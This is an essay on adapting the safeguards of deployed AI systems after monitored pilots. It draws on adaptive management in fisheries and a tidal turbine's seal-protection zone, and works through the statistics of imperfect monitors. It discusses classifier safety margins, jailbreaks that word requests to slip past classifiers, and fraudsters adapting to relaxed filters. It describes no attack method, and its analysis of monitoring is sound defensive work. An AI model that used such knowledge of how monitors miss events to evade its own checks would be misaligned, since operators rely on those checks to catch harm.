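# Revising the safeguards on deployed AI systems after a monitored pilot

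## Pilots, safeguards and the method of adaptive management

Operators often release an AI system to the public in stages. They give it to a few users first, or restrict it tightly, and watch the effects before deciding how far to relax these limits. A pilot is a deployment limited by users, tasks, place or time, which the operator runs partly to learn what the system does. The operator normally starts with a forecast of the effects, based on tests or models and stated clearly enough for results to contradict it. If they do, the operator has to decide whether and how to change the restrictions. People who manage fisheries, rivers and forests have faced similar decisions since the 1970s, and they have a method for making them called adaptive management.

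Suppose a bank pilots an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, on 5,000 customer accounts. The agent can change an address, refund a fee or cancel a regular payment. Tests before launch led the bank to expect about 40 harmful actions a month, such as a refund to the wrong person. In the first month, the bank's reviewers find 10. The agent may be less harmful than forecast, because the tests may have been harder than real customers' requests. Or it may have taken about 40 harmful actions, of which the reviewers caught only one in four. The bank cannot tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

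A safeguard is any restriction or check on a deployed system, and the bank has several. An employee approves every refund above $200. A classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and blocked, stops requests that look like fraud. The bank has set it to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and those deliberately blocked requests are its safety margin. The bank can refuse a blocked request or use a fallback, which means passing it to a less capable model. The bank also keeps the agent away from the accounts of customers who have recently died, because it doesn't know whether the agent would do harm there. These accounts are a precautionary exclusion zone, which is a place, subject or use that an operator closes because its risk is uncertain.

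The monitor is whatever detects harmful events during deployment, whether people, software or customers' reports. Its sensitivity is the share of real harmful events that it detects, so reviewers who catch one in four have a sensitivity of 25 percent. A false positive is a harmless event that a monitor or filter treats as harmful. After the pilot, the bank can loosen, keep or tighten a safeguard. It may also have set a trigger in advance, which is a result that obliges it to change a safeguard. For instance, two refunds to the wrong person in one week might end the agent's power to issue refunds.

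Comparing the count with the forecast, and asking whether the monitor works, gives four combinations.

| | Reliable monitor | Unreliable monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful events than forecast | The system is probably safer than the tests suggested | The system may be safer, or the monitor may have missed the harm |
| More harmful events than forecast | The system is probably more harmful than the tests suggested | False positives may have inflated the count, or the true number may be higher still |

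The bank knows which row it is in but not which column. This matters most when the count is low. A high count usually prompts an investigation, which tends to expose a bad monitor, but a low count pleases everyone, so nobody investigates. Arithmetic can show how far a given sensitivity distorts a count, and a decision rule can weigh the consequences of each possible mistake. Both require the bank to have written down what it expected to see, and why, before it looked.

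### Where the method comes from

The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978). The book is about environmental impact assessment, the practice of predicting a project's effects before it goes ahead, and deals with practical problems such as fisheries and pest control. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, the Austrian research institute that co-sponsored the book, says in *Adaptive Environmental Management* that its main idea is that planners should take uncertainty into account instead of trying to eliminate it. The book also warned that institutions that suppress surprise can "'forget' the existence of limits until it is too late."

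Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia who had worked with Holling, took the argument further. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), he wrote that managers had traditionally dealt with uncertainty either by proceeding with great caution or by acting as though there were none and hoping that mistakes would show up by themselves. He rejected both approaches and argued that managers should treat their own policies as experiments, because they learn what a fish population can bear mainly by managing it.

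His main example is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Managers decide how many adults to let through to spawn, and four years later the offspring return. In the records from 1939 to 1973, more spawners had meant more returning fish, roughly in proportion. That suggested letting more fish spawn, up to some point of diminishing returns, but the records gave no hint of where that point lay. Walters drew two curves through the data. On one, the number of returning fish levels off as spawners increase. On the other it peaks and then falls. In an exercise for students he gives them as formulas, where *S* is the number of spawners, *R* the number of returning fish (both in millions) and *w* the random variation of a given year:

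Peaking curve: *R* = *S* · exp(1.96 − 0.44*S* + *w*)

Levelling curve: *R* = *S* · exp(*w*) / (0.1237 + 0.1025*S*)

Without *w*, the formulas give 4.6 and 4.4 million returning fish for 1 million spawners, and 5.7 and 7.0 million for 3 million spawners. Because *w* has a standard deviation of 0.3, returns in an ordinary year differ from the curve by roughly 30 percent, which is much more than the gap between the two curves at 1 million spawners. On a rough calculation from these formulas, an observer who starts with even odds on the two curves and wants odds of 20 to 1 on the right one needs about 13 years of data if managers let 3 million fish spawn each year. At 1.5 million a year, where the curves almost coincide, the observer needs well over a thousand years of data.

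So caution can greatly reduce how much people learn. Some biologists opposed letting more fish spawn, arguing that fishermen would immediately lose catch and that basic research could settle the question without disturbing anything. Walters replied that small local studies cannot reveal effects such as disease outbreaks, which appear only when large numbers of fish crowd together. The bank has a similar problem, because as long as an employee approves every refund above $200, the pilot yields almost no evidence about what the agent would do with large refunds on its own.

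### The cycle, step by step

The US Department of the Interior, which manages wildlife refuges and national parks, turned these ideas into a procedure for its staff. *Adaptive Management* (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro, 2009) divides the procedure into nine steps. Five set up the project, and the other four repeat for as long as the project runs.

To set up the process, the people with a stake in the outcome must first agree on the scope of the problem and commit to seeing the process through. They then state objectives that someone can measure by a certain date. Raising the diversity of amphibians in a watershed by 25 percent is a measurable objective, while "improve water quality" gives no way to tell whether anyone has achieved it. The bank might aim for fewer than 20 harmful actions a month within half a year, with staff handling no more than a third of requests. Next, the participants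 list the actions open to them and write down rival models of how the system works. A model can be a set of equations or a couple of sentences, provided that it predicts what each action will do. Finally, they design a monitoring plan around the decisions that the data will have to inform.

After that the managers choose an action, monitor the response, compare it with what each model predicted, and choose again. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set the rules for duck hunting this way since 1995. Biologists disagreed about how hunting affects a duck's chance of surviving the year, and about whether crowding reduces breeding. Two views on each question gave four models of the mallard population, each with a degree of confidence. Every year the Service sets the hunting rules, surveys the ducks afterwards, and shifts confidence towards the models that predicted well. A common way to do this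 is Bayes' rule, though the method doesn't require it. The rule multiplies the confidence in each model by the probability that model had assigned to the actual result, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Williams and colleagues insist that rival models must predict different responses to management. If they all predict the same response, finding out which is right will not improve management. The bank has this problem. In one model, the agent causes 10 harmful actions a month and the reviewers catch all of them. In the other, it causes 40 and the reviewers catch a quarter. Both models predict that the reviewers will catch about 10 a month. Bayes' rule multiplies the bank's confidence in each model by the same number, so a year of such counts would leave the bank as unsure as it was on the first day.

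The bank needs a test for which the models predict different results. It could have staff plant 20 harmful actions on dummy accounts without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers are as good as the bank hopes, they will find all 20. If they catch only a quarter of harmful actions, they will find about five. The bank would learn more from one such exercise than from many months of ordinary counts.

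A poor monitor is only one possible reason for a gap between forecast and result. Williams and colleagues mention wrong assumptions, actions that staff carried out badly, and changes in outside conditions. The bank's branches may have switched on the refund function late, giving the agent fewer chances to go wrong, or the pilot's volunteers may have had unusually simple accounts. A bank that wrote down its assumptions can check them one at a time. Less often, the managers should also revisit the set-up itself, because the objectives or the list of harms may have been wrong from the beginning.

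### Trial and error, and the passive and active forms

Williams and colleagues distinguish adaptive management from watching a system and fixing what breaks, although many operators would equate the two. They use the US National Research Council's definition, which states that adaptive management is "not a 'trial and error' process", and add that merely changing course after a policy fails can make matters worse. According to Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, trial and error starts from a particular problem and the observations that bear on it, while adaptive management uses systematic monitoring to detect surprises. A bank that waits for complaints, for example, can miss harms that customers don't complain about.

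Preset triggers help to keep the two separate. Williams and colleagues ask managers whether they have identified the thresholds that call for a change and the action they will take on reaching one. Fixing both beforehand makes it harder for a team with a launch date to explain away an awkward result. Precautions can also start strict and change as evidence comes in. The operators of SeaGen, a tidal turbine in Northern Ireland, took this approach with marine mammals. But a trigger can respond only to what the monitor reports. If the reviewers miss three harmful actions in four, the bank's rule about two wrong refunds in a week may never come into force, which will look like evidence that the system is safe.

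Adaptive management proper has a passive form and an active form. Passive managers acknowledge uncertainty and update their models as data arrive, but they choose each action for its expected results, and learning is a by-product. Active managers choose actions partly for what those actions will reveal. A bank working passively would leave the $200 limit in place, watch, and revise. A bank working actively would randomly assign accounts to limits of, say, $50, $200 and $800, and compare the groups. It would space the limits widely because a few very different options are easier to tell apart than many similar ones. Managers of the Five Rivers project in coastal Oregon used this approach on 32,000 acres of national forest, comparing three treatments: closing the roads and otherwise leaving plantations alone, thinning plantations lightly and often, and thinning them heavily before closing the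 roads for 30 years.

Many organisations monitor closely without practising adaptive management. Williams and colleagues describe managers who track the state of a resource and respond to it without recognising any uncertainty about how the resource works. They note that people often mistake this for adaptive management. A team that watches a dashboard of incidents and reacts when the number rises would be doing the same thing.

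Managers learn faster with the active form, but its full experimental version achieves this by postponing some of the results that management exists to produce. In the bank's case, some customers would have a looser safeguard than the bank thinks best, purely so that the bank can learn. The bank would have to justify this, and for serious harms there may be no justification. Planted test cases avoid much of the difficulty because no real customer bears the risk. Walters clearly prefers the active form. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997), he writes that he and his colleagues came to use "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms.

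### When the method suits a problem

Adaptive management is for situations in which managers have a strong influence on a system but don't know what their actions will do. Both conditions generally hold for an AI agent that runs on its operator's own servers. Resolving the uncertainty must also be able to change the decision. If the bank's lawyers would insist on human approval for large refunds whatever the pilot found, learning how the agent handles large refunds has no value for that decision, and the bank should spend its money on studying a different question.

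The effects must show up in time for the next decision. Ducks respond to one year's hunting rules before the Service sets the next year's, whereas a forest may take decades to respond. A log records an AI agent's actions within seconds, but any harm can take much longer to surface. A customer may notice a wrong payment after six weeks, or never. The effects also have to be large, since field monitoring seldom picks up subtle differences, and Williams and colleagues warn that imprecise monitoring can mislead managers. A month on 5,000 accounts can provide some evidence about an error that happens 40 times, but very little about one that empties the savings in one account in a million.

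Learning also has to go faster than the system changes, which is harder with AI than with mallards. Mallards bred in much the same way in 2009 as in 1995, but the bank's supplier may replace the model underneath the agent halfway through the pilot, and fraudsters adjust to whatever defences they find. Evidence about the old version applies only in part to the new one, and nobody can be sure which part.

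Adaptive management also requires decisions that managers can revisit. The standard counterexample is the removal of a large dam, which happens once. Safeguard settings on a hosted system are easy to reverse, and the bank can restore the $200 limit in minutes. But money stolen in the meantime may never be recovered, and a leaked medical history cannot be made private again. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot recall the copies, so that decision is similar to removing a dam.

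Williams and colleagues are wary of adaptive management where the worst case is unacceptable, such as the extinction of a species, but they don't rule it out. They say that thresholds that stop the experiment early may be enough, and that managers should also count the risk of leaving things as they are. Walters likewise says of experiments that might harm rare species that the existing policy often gives those species very uncertain protection too. The bank's employees also send refunds to the wrong people, and an honest comparison has to include their mistakes.

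Even when all these conditions hold, a small pilot can mislead about a large release. When Walters and his colleague Ray Hilborn proposed letting more sockeye spawn across the whole Fraser system, government biologists offered to try it on one or a few spawning sites, which would cost the fishery far less. Walters and Hilborn thought the small trial would mislead, because fish might recolonise abandoned spawning grounds only when total numbers rose a great deal. They had seen something similar in pink salmon, a related species. Observers counted a few thousand in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river. Organised fraudsters may also respond to scale, since they have little reason to study an agent that serves 5,000 accounts and much more reason to study one that serves 5 million. So even with a perfect monitor, the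 bank could get a low count in the pilot that it would be wrong to extrapolate to the full release.

Adaptive management suits AI deployment best where harms are fairly frequent, individually small and quick to surface. Where harms are rare, hidden or permanent, a pilot can provide only some, and possibly little, of the evidence for loosening a safeguard.

### The record, and the charge of delay

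Few organisations have carried the method through. In the 20 years to 1997, Walters took part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Most of the others either ended with no visible product or went on building models indefinitely. He gave several reasons. Agencies kept refining their models instead of testing policies in the field. They judged experiments too costly or too risky, often without asking how safe the existing policy was. Staff protected their own research programmes and management regimes, and environmentalists disagreed among themselves about what to protect. The first problem could also arise in AI, where a developer could keep refining its pre-release tests and never run a pilot that might contradict them.

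Ten years later, little had changed. In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, Walters (2007) reviewed more than 100 attempts and called most of them failures, in the sense that nobody ever carried out an experimental programme. He blamed a lack of resources for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading such a programme. Legally requiring adaptive management does not solve these problems. California's law on marine reserves required an adaptive approach, but Walters observes in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show which reserves worked.

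Some of these obstacles should be lower for AI. An operator with thousands of similar accounts can run a controlled comparison that nobody could run on the Fraser River, and the service generates much of the raw data as it runs. But operators seem likely to be just as unwilling to admit uncertainty and just as tempted to economise on reviewers.

Holly Doremus, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that adaptive management can give agencies cover for putting off politically controversial limits on economic activity. An agency that promises to monitor and adapt can approve a project now and postpone the hard decision, which it may never make. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, Doremus quotes J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman, whose 2010 article on adaptive management in the courts describes the method as having spread through natural resource policy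 "to the point of ubiquity". She also cites them among the writers who have discussed its problems of incentives, accountability and flexibility. The same concern applies to AI pilots, because a company can easily tell a regulator "We will monitor the pilot and adjust" without committing to anything specific.

Defenders answer that much of what is called adaptive management is something else. Williams and colleagues attribute many of the failures to people applying the method where it was unsuitable. *Putting the M&E Back into Adaptive ManageM&Ent*, a conference abstract, lists "we'll adapt if we find a problem" among the common misconceptions, along with the belief that adaptive management removes the need for regulatory control. *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management* concedes that the method has failed more often than not and suits only some problems,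 but holds that it has great potential for those. Parma, in *What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?*, points out that people place too much confidence in their forecasts, a tendency the method counters by making them acknowledge uncertainty and follow a plan.

This reply is partly convincing. Most of the failures Walters counted were failures to start, so they are little evidence of how well the method works when it is used. But a defence that treats every failure as misuse is hard to test, and a method that capable agencies regularly fail to carry out has a practical defect, even if it has merits in theory. An AI company that adopts it should expect the same difficulties unless it has a specific reason not to.

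Doremus does not want to abandon the method either. She wants managers to show beforehand, in a formal analysis, what they could learn, how the knowledge would improve their decisions, and whether the improvement would be worth the cost. For large or high-profile programmes, outside experts should review that analysis. She puts the question of whether managers can learn ahead of those about motives and accountability, because it makes sense to ask whether they want to learn only if they can. For the bank, that means finding out how many harmful actions its reviewers can detect before giving any weight to the 10 they found.

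## Precautionary exclusion zones and how they are narrowed

The bank keeps its agent away from the accounts of customers who have recently died. After a year the agent will have harmed none of those accounts, but the bank still won't know whether it would have done so with access. Every precautionary exclusion zone has this problem, because operators can't collect evidence about how an agent behaves in an area that is closed to it.

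To size a zone, an operator starts from the worst credible effect, meaning the most serious harm that well-informed people think could happen. The operator closes enough to prevent that harm, then somewhat more as a margin for ignorance, because the estimate may be wrong. For the bank, the worst credible effect might be the agent paying a dead customer's savings to a fraudster posing as the executor. That would justify closing the account until the real executor has proved who they are. If the bank adds six months because it isn't sure how long such frauds take to emerge, those six months are the margin.

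From the first day of the zone, executors have to wait for a member of staff, and the bank has to pay for the staff. The bank can see the delays and the expense but not the frauds it has prevented, so pressure to narrow the zone tends to build whether or not anyone has learned anything. Narrowing is justified if the bank finds that the closed accounts are less dangerous than it feared, or that it can now catch a fraud when it has less time to do so. A year without harm while the accounts stay closed is not evidence of either.

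### The turbine in Strangford Lough

The precautionary zone around SeaGen, a tidal turbine in Northern Ireland, shrank in steps that are unusually well documented. The developer, Marine Current Turbines, installed SeaGen in April 2008 in the Narrows, a channel about 8 km long between Strangford Lough and the Irish Sea. The turbine had two 16 m rotors, one on either side of a central pile, and the blade tips reached 12 metres a second. The lough is a protected area, partly because harbour seals breed there, and a seal travelling between the lough and the sea has to pass within 500 m of the turbine.

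The worst credible effect of the SeaGen turbine in Strangford Lough was that a blade would kill a seal. According to *SeaGen Environmental Monitoring Programme Final Report* (Keenan, Sparling and colleagues, 2011), the 2005 environmental assessment forecast that some effects on protected wildlife were uncertain but that damage to the site as a whole was unlikely. The regulator therefore granted a licence with conditions, which Fortune (2012) lists in *SeaGen, Strangford Lough*. Observers on the pile could have the rotors stopped, and the turbine ran only in daylight. The developer also had to monitor wildlife throughout and develop a sonar system as further protection. A Science Group reviewed the results and had to agree to any change. It had an independent chair, but its members included the developer, its consultants and the scientists who collected the data, as well as the regulator.

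At first the operators stopped the rotors whenever an observer saw a seal within 200 m. Marine Current Turbines' *SeaGen Tidal Turbine*, a set of slides from about 2010, gives the date of each later change. The table lists these dates with the main monitoring evidence available by then.

| From | Rule | Evidence by that date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Stop at 200 m, run in daylight only, observers on the pile | The forecast, and about three years of wildlife surveys from before installation |
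| December 2008 | Stop at 100 m | Four shutdowns since July, and no dead seal linked to the turbine, but the rotors had turned very little |
| April 2009 | Stop at 50 m | One more shutdown, in mid-December, and still no dead seal linked to the turbine |
| October 2009 | Stop at 30 m, sonar replaces the observers | Ten more shutdowns from May to July, and a comparison of the sonar with the observers |
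| April 2010 | Stop at 30 m, run day and night | 19 shutdowns prompted by sonar from July 2009 to February 2010, and results from using the sonar at night |

The records disagree on some details. *SeaGen Environmental Monitoring Programme* (Bedford and Fortune, 2010) still gives the distance as 50 m in April 2010, but *Harbour seals (Phoca vitulina) around an operational tidal turbine in Strangford Narrows* (Sparling, Lonergan and McConnell, 2017) confirms that it was 30 m by the spring of 2010. Keenan and colleagues say that the observers left in August 2009.

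Marine Current Turbines insisted that every change be based on evidence, and Fortune describes a planned order for the changes, ending with a case for abolishing the shutdowns. Neither names a result that would have permitted or ruled out a particular step, so neither the evidence requirement nor the planned order was a trigger. Scientists at the Sea Mammal Research Unit, who ran the seal monitoring, suggested treating a change of more than 50 percent in seal movements as significant. The final monitoring report still listed that definition as a matter for discussion.

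The first reduction, when the developer halved the shutdown distance in December, was based on the least evidence. Saunders, Snowball and Fortune (2009), in *SeaGen Environmental Monitoring Programme*, warned that the rotors had turned so little between July and October 2008 that nobody would understand the real effects until the turbine ran more or less continuously. They also reported that tagged seals had spent as much time near the site in 2008 as in 2006. Keenan and colleagues describe a later analysis of the same two years, which found strong evidence that seals had used the water within 300 m of the turbine less in 2008. The reduction was defensible mainly because a seal 100 m away is in no danger from a blade, so the only question was whether the operators would still have time to stop the rotors.

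### What the sonar could detect

That question depended on the sonar, which emitted pulses of sound and displayed large objects within about 80 m of the turbine. The Science Group did not accept it as a safeguard until the scientists checked it against the observers. For 135 hours, one person watched the sonar screen while another watched the water. In the area up to 100 m directly upstream, the sonar picked up 46.7 percent of the mammals the observer saw. It first detected them at distances of 17 to 67 m, with a median of about 33 m.

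The sonar missed half the seals that observers saw, which seems inadequate for a monitor. The scientists replied that sonar works worst in the top two or three metres of water, where the observers could see the animals, and that its detection rate deeper down would probably be higher and might approach 100 percent. They may have been right, but the comparison could not confirm it. The upper edge of the rotors was between 3 and 7 m below the surface, so the observers could check the sonar only above the blades. Experts still had to judge how sensitive it was at the depth where a seal could die.

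The operators could compensate by stopping the turbine for doubtful targets. Saunders and colleagues recognised that this would cause more unnecessary shutdowns, and hoped that experience would gradually reduce them. The observers had matched only 16 percent of sonar targets to a mammal. Many of the others were probably diving birds, weed or debris, although some may have been seals that never surfaced in view. By July 2011 the sonar had detected 1,948 targets while the turbine was running, and the operators had shut it down 342 times.

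A rough calculation gives the distance needed to stop the rotors before a seal reached them. The current in the Narrows reaches 4 metres a second, and Sparling and colleagues rejected as implausible any tag reading that showed a seal moving more than 2.5 metres a second faster than the current, so a seal could approach at up to 6.5 metres a second. The sonar took about six seconds to complete a sweep, and an operator needed about three more to stop the rotors. In those nine seconds the seal would travel 59 m. On these figures, a 100 m limit left a comfortable margin and a 50 m limit left none. At 30 m, a fast seal could cross the whole zone between two sweeps.

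Keenan and colleagues nevertheless expressed high confidence that the turbine could stop in time. Most seals would have been slower than this, and an operator who saw one coming could stop the turbine before it crossed the line. In Fortune's log, three of the ten shutdowns between May and July 2009 happened with the seal 70 or 80 m away, although the limit was by then 50 m. The operators seem to have kept some margin in practice even though the written limit no longer included one. But the observers, who had called ten of the first 15 shutdowns, left soon afterwards.

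### What the tags could not show

The best evidence about the seals came from electronic tags, which scientists glued to their fur in 2006 (before the turbine was installed), 2008 (during installation) and 2010 (when it was in full operation). Sparling and colleagues analysed data from the 32 tags that lasted more than ten days. The turbine ran intermittently in 2010, so they could compare each seal's behaviour with the rotors on and off. On average, the seals passed the site 20 percent less often when the turbine was running (95 percent confidence interval: 10 to 50 percent). In daylight the reduction was 57 percent.

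The seals also seemed to keep their distance from the turbine. In 2006 most had swum down the middle of the channel, but in 2010 they tended to pass about 250 m to either side of it. This result is weaker, because only eight seals in each year provided enough data to compare and the difference between the years was not statistically significant. The pattern was also much the same whether or not the rotors were turning, so the seals may have been avoiding the structure or following a habit rather than reacting to the blades.

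None of this shows what a seal does when it is a few metres from a moving blade. Because the operators stopped the rotors, Sparling and colleagues write, their study "cannot provide any information regarding the behaviour of animals in very close range". The gap matters because the number of deaths depends on three things:

deaths = close approaches × share of seals that fail to dodge × share of strikes that kill

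The tags and sonar gave information about close approaches, but the shutdowns left the other two terms almost unknown. Between April and July 2010 the operators shut the turbine down 121 times. If 100 of those shutdowns were for seals, and 99 percent of the seals would have dodged the blades, the shutdowns prevented about one strike. If only 90 percent would have dodged, they prevented ten, in a lough with only about 200 harbour seals. The monitoring records would look the same in both cases.

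Vets examined every seal carcass found in the area, including 24 in the second half of 2008, and linked none to the turbine. Since the sonar probably missed some seals, a few may have swum past moving rotors and survived, which is mildly encouraging. But nobody knows how many did, and not every carcass is found. Population counts were also inconclusive. Harbour seals in the lough and the Narrows fell from 124 in the 2002 count to 38 in 2010, but numbers fell along the whole coast and the decline began before SeaGen arrived.

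Narrowing the zone from 200 m to 30 m therefore tested the sonar and the stop button, but hardly tested whether seals could avoid the blades. The outer edges of the two rotors were 43 m apart, so the blades reached about 22 m either side of the pile, and a seal at the 30 m line was still beyond their reach. Removing the last 30 m would have made the seals' safety depend on their own reactions. Marine Current Turbines listed "Zero?" as a possible future distance in 2010, and in May 2012 Fortune expected a decision soon on ending the shutdowns. The monitoring programme had already ended in 2011. The turbine ran until late 2015, according to MarineSpace's *Decommissioning of the SeaGen tidal turbine in Strangford Lough, Northern Ireland* (2016).

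Sparling and colleagues learned more from the intermittent running than from any comparison between years, so they recommend that developers, where possible, switch turbines on and off to a plan, as an experiment. They doubt that commercial operators will make this a priority, although the stops and starts of commissioning may produce a similar contrast by accident.

### Safety margins and closed districts

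An AI developer can draw an exclusion zone around a subject instead of a place. A classifier might rank requests from plainly safe to plainly harmful. It has to block the harmful end, and usually also the ambiguous requests next to it, such as requests to find flaws in software, which might come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix them. The safety margin lies beyond those, toward the safe end. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic made this margin much larger for its Claude Fable 5 model than for any earlier model.

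The margin allows for the classifier's own mistakes and also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards. Anthropic argues that someone who gets only slightly past the classifier will usually get an answer that falls within the margin and is very unlikely to be harmful. However, the margin also increases the number of false positives.

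This reasoning assumes that the classifier ranks requests in roughly the right order. If a harmful request looks entirely innocent, the classifier will rank it among the safest, and widening the margin a little will not catch it, just as a longer shutdown distance would not have saved a seal that the sonar never detected. Jailbreakers also deliberately look for harmful requests that the classifier will rank as safe.

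For driverless cars, the exclusion zone is an area on a map. A company may keep its cars out of a district with steep, narrow streets or an unusual railway crossing, either by choice or because a regulator's permit requires it. The cars then build up no driving record there. Millions of miles driven elsewhere provide some evidence about ordinary driving, but little about the steep streets or the crossing that led to the exclusion.

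In both cases, opening the zone in strips, starting with the part that looks safest, has limits, as SeaGen shows. A developer who opens the outer strip of a safety margin learns about requests that were probably harmless anyway, and good results there do not justify allowing the ambiguous ones.

### Learning inside a closed zone

AI developers have ways to learn about a closed zone that the operators of SeaGen lacked, because software can process a request without anyone acting on the result. One is shadow mode, in which the strict filter still decides what happens while a looser filter examines the same requests and records what it would have done. Suppose the bank's fraud classifier blocks 2,000 requests a month and the looser one would block 800 of them. The bank's reviewers read the 1,200 requests on which the filters disagree and judge 12 to be harmful. Switching filters would let through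 1,188 harmless requests and 12 harmful ones a month. To test a self-driving car this way, a human drives through the closed district while the software records how it would have steered and braked. If the driver braked for a cyclist and the software would not have, the company has found a fault without hurting anyone.

The bank should be careful with the figure of 12, because it does not know how many of those harmful requests would have led to losses. The reviewers may also have missed some, since a fraudster's request can look like an honest one. Most importantly, people sent those requests while the strict filter was in force. Once fraudsters notice that the bank has relaxed it, they may send many more. Shadow driving has a similar weakness, because the software never controls the car. If the software had changed lanes, other drivers would have reacted, but the recording contains only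 their reactions to the human driver.

Replaying blocked requests offline answers part of this. The bank can give the 12 harmful requests to a copy of the agent connected to dummy accounts and see what it does. It may find that the agent refuses eight of them without the filter. A developer can also give the same requests to weaker models that anyone can already use, to see whether the blocked answers would have added anything. But a replay normally stops where the recorded conversation stopped. A fraudster whom the agent refused would try again with a better story, and an attacker would ask follow-up questions. A replay also can't show what a person would have done with the answer.

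An operator can open an exclusion zone first to vetted users, whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, by releasing it to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Vetted users ask follow-up questions, make honest mistakes and run into problems that testers didn't think of, so their experience is good evidence if the operator closed the zone for fear of accidents. For example, a bank that opened dead customers' accounts to a few law firms it knows well could learn a lot about complicated estates, but almost nothing about impostors, because the vetting is meant to keep them out.

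Opening part of the zone at random is the nearest equivalent to switching a turbine on and off. The bank could let the looser filter decide for a random one in 20 of the 1,200 disputed requests each month. That would release 60 a month, or 720 a year, of which about seven would be harmful if the reviewers' judgements were right. Unlike the other methods, this would show what happens when ordinary, unvetted customers get through and the agent acts on their requests. The bank could justify it for small refunds that it can repay, but not for a dead customer's life savings. It would still not learn how fraudsters would respond if the whole zone were opened, since a trick that works one time in 20 may not be worth attempting.

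## Comparing pilot results with the forecast when the monitor misses events

Suppose the bank's agent completes 20,000 tasks in a larger pilot. Tests before launch gave a forecast of 1 harmful action per 1,000 tasks, so the bank expects 20 harmful actions. The monitor, a classifier backed by human reviewers, finds 4, and the reviewers confirm that all 4 were harmful. As in the smaller pilot, whether the bank can conclude that the agent is five times safer than forecast depends on the monitor's sensitivity.

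### What four detections are worth

Some of the gap between 4 and 20 might be luck, since an agent with a steady rate of harm will still do more damage in some months than others. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count for a given average. They can also work backwards from a count to the range of averages that fit it. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* puts the exact 95 percent interval for a count of 4 at 1.09 to 10.24, far below the forecast of 20.

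That interval is for harmful actions the monitor detects. If the monitor has sensitivity *s*, the average number of detections is *s* times the average number of harmful actions, so the bank has to divide the count and both ends of the interval by *s*.

| Sensitivity | Estimated harmful actions | 95 percent interval | Chance of 4 or fewer detections if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 1 in 59,000 |
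| 50 percent | 8 | 2.2 to 20.5 | 3 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 | 5.4 to 51.2 | 63 percent |

With a perfect monitor, the 4 detections almost rule out the forecast of 20 events. At 50 percent sensitivity, the interval just reaches 20, so the forecast is doubtful but still possible. At 20 percent, the estimate equals the forecast, and the agent could be more than twice as harmful as the bank expected. The interval excludes 20 only if sensitivity is above about 51 percent, so the bank needs to know whether the monitor exceeds that threshold, but not its exact sensitivity.

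These figures are accurate only if the forecast is exact, which it seldom is. If the bank based its forecast on 5 harmful actions in 5,000 test tasks, chance affected that count too. Allowing for this, a gap at least this large in the agent's favour would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time with a perfect monitor, and about 14 percent of the time with a monitor that catches half of harmful actions.

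The Poisson distribution also assumes that harmful actions occur independently. If one fraudster fooled the agent four times with the same story, the bank has observed only one incident, and the true interval is wider than the one in the table. Counting incidents instead of actions helps, provided the forecast is for incidents defined the same way.

### A pilot with no detections

If the monitor had found no events, dividing by sensitivity would not help, because the result would be zero whatever the sensitivity. The bank could still work out how high the true rate could be before finding none would be surprising.

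Let *p* be the probability that a task includes a harmful action. The monitor catches a harmful action with probability *s*, so each task leads to a detection with probability *s* × *p*. The probability that *n* tasks produce no detection at all is (1 − *s* × *p*)^*n*. The bank wants the value of *p* at which that probability has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − *s* × *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x* when *x* is small, gives *n* × *s* × *p* ≈ 3.0, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. So with 95 percent confidence the true rate is below about

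*p* = 3 / (*s* × *n*)

For 20,000 tasks the limit is 0.15 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks with perfect sensitivity, 0.3 at 50 percent and 0.75 at 20 percent. In the pilot as a whole, that means 3, 6 or 15 harmful actions. All three are below 20, so even a poor monitor's silence would be evidence against the forecast. (McMaster University's table gives 3.69 instead of 3 for a count of zero, because its intervals reserve half of the 5 percent for the lower end.)

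Medical researchers call the version of the formula that assumes perfect sensitivity the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to people who review drug trials, but also advises them to check how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. As the monitor's sensitivity *s* approaches zero, the limit grows without bound. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on a food-ordering agent that marked none of 100 test conversations as failures. Human review confirmed 23 defects in those conversations, a number that no formula could have calculated from the check's result of zero.

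The formula can also be used to work out, before a pilot begins, how many tasks it needs. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain how vets decide whether a region is free of a cattle disease. The vets assume that the disease is present at some chosen low rate, and reject that assumption only if their tests find nothing and would very probably have detected the disease at that rate. The bank could likewise choose a rate that it would not accept, say 0.5 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks. To rule out that rate, it would need 6,000 tasks without a detection if its monitor were perfect, and 30,000 if the monitor caught only a fifth of harmful actions. A pilot of 20,000 tasks would be too short with the weaker monitor.

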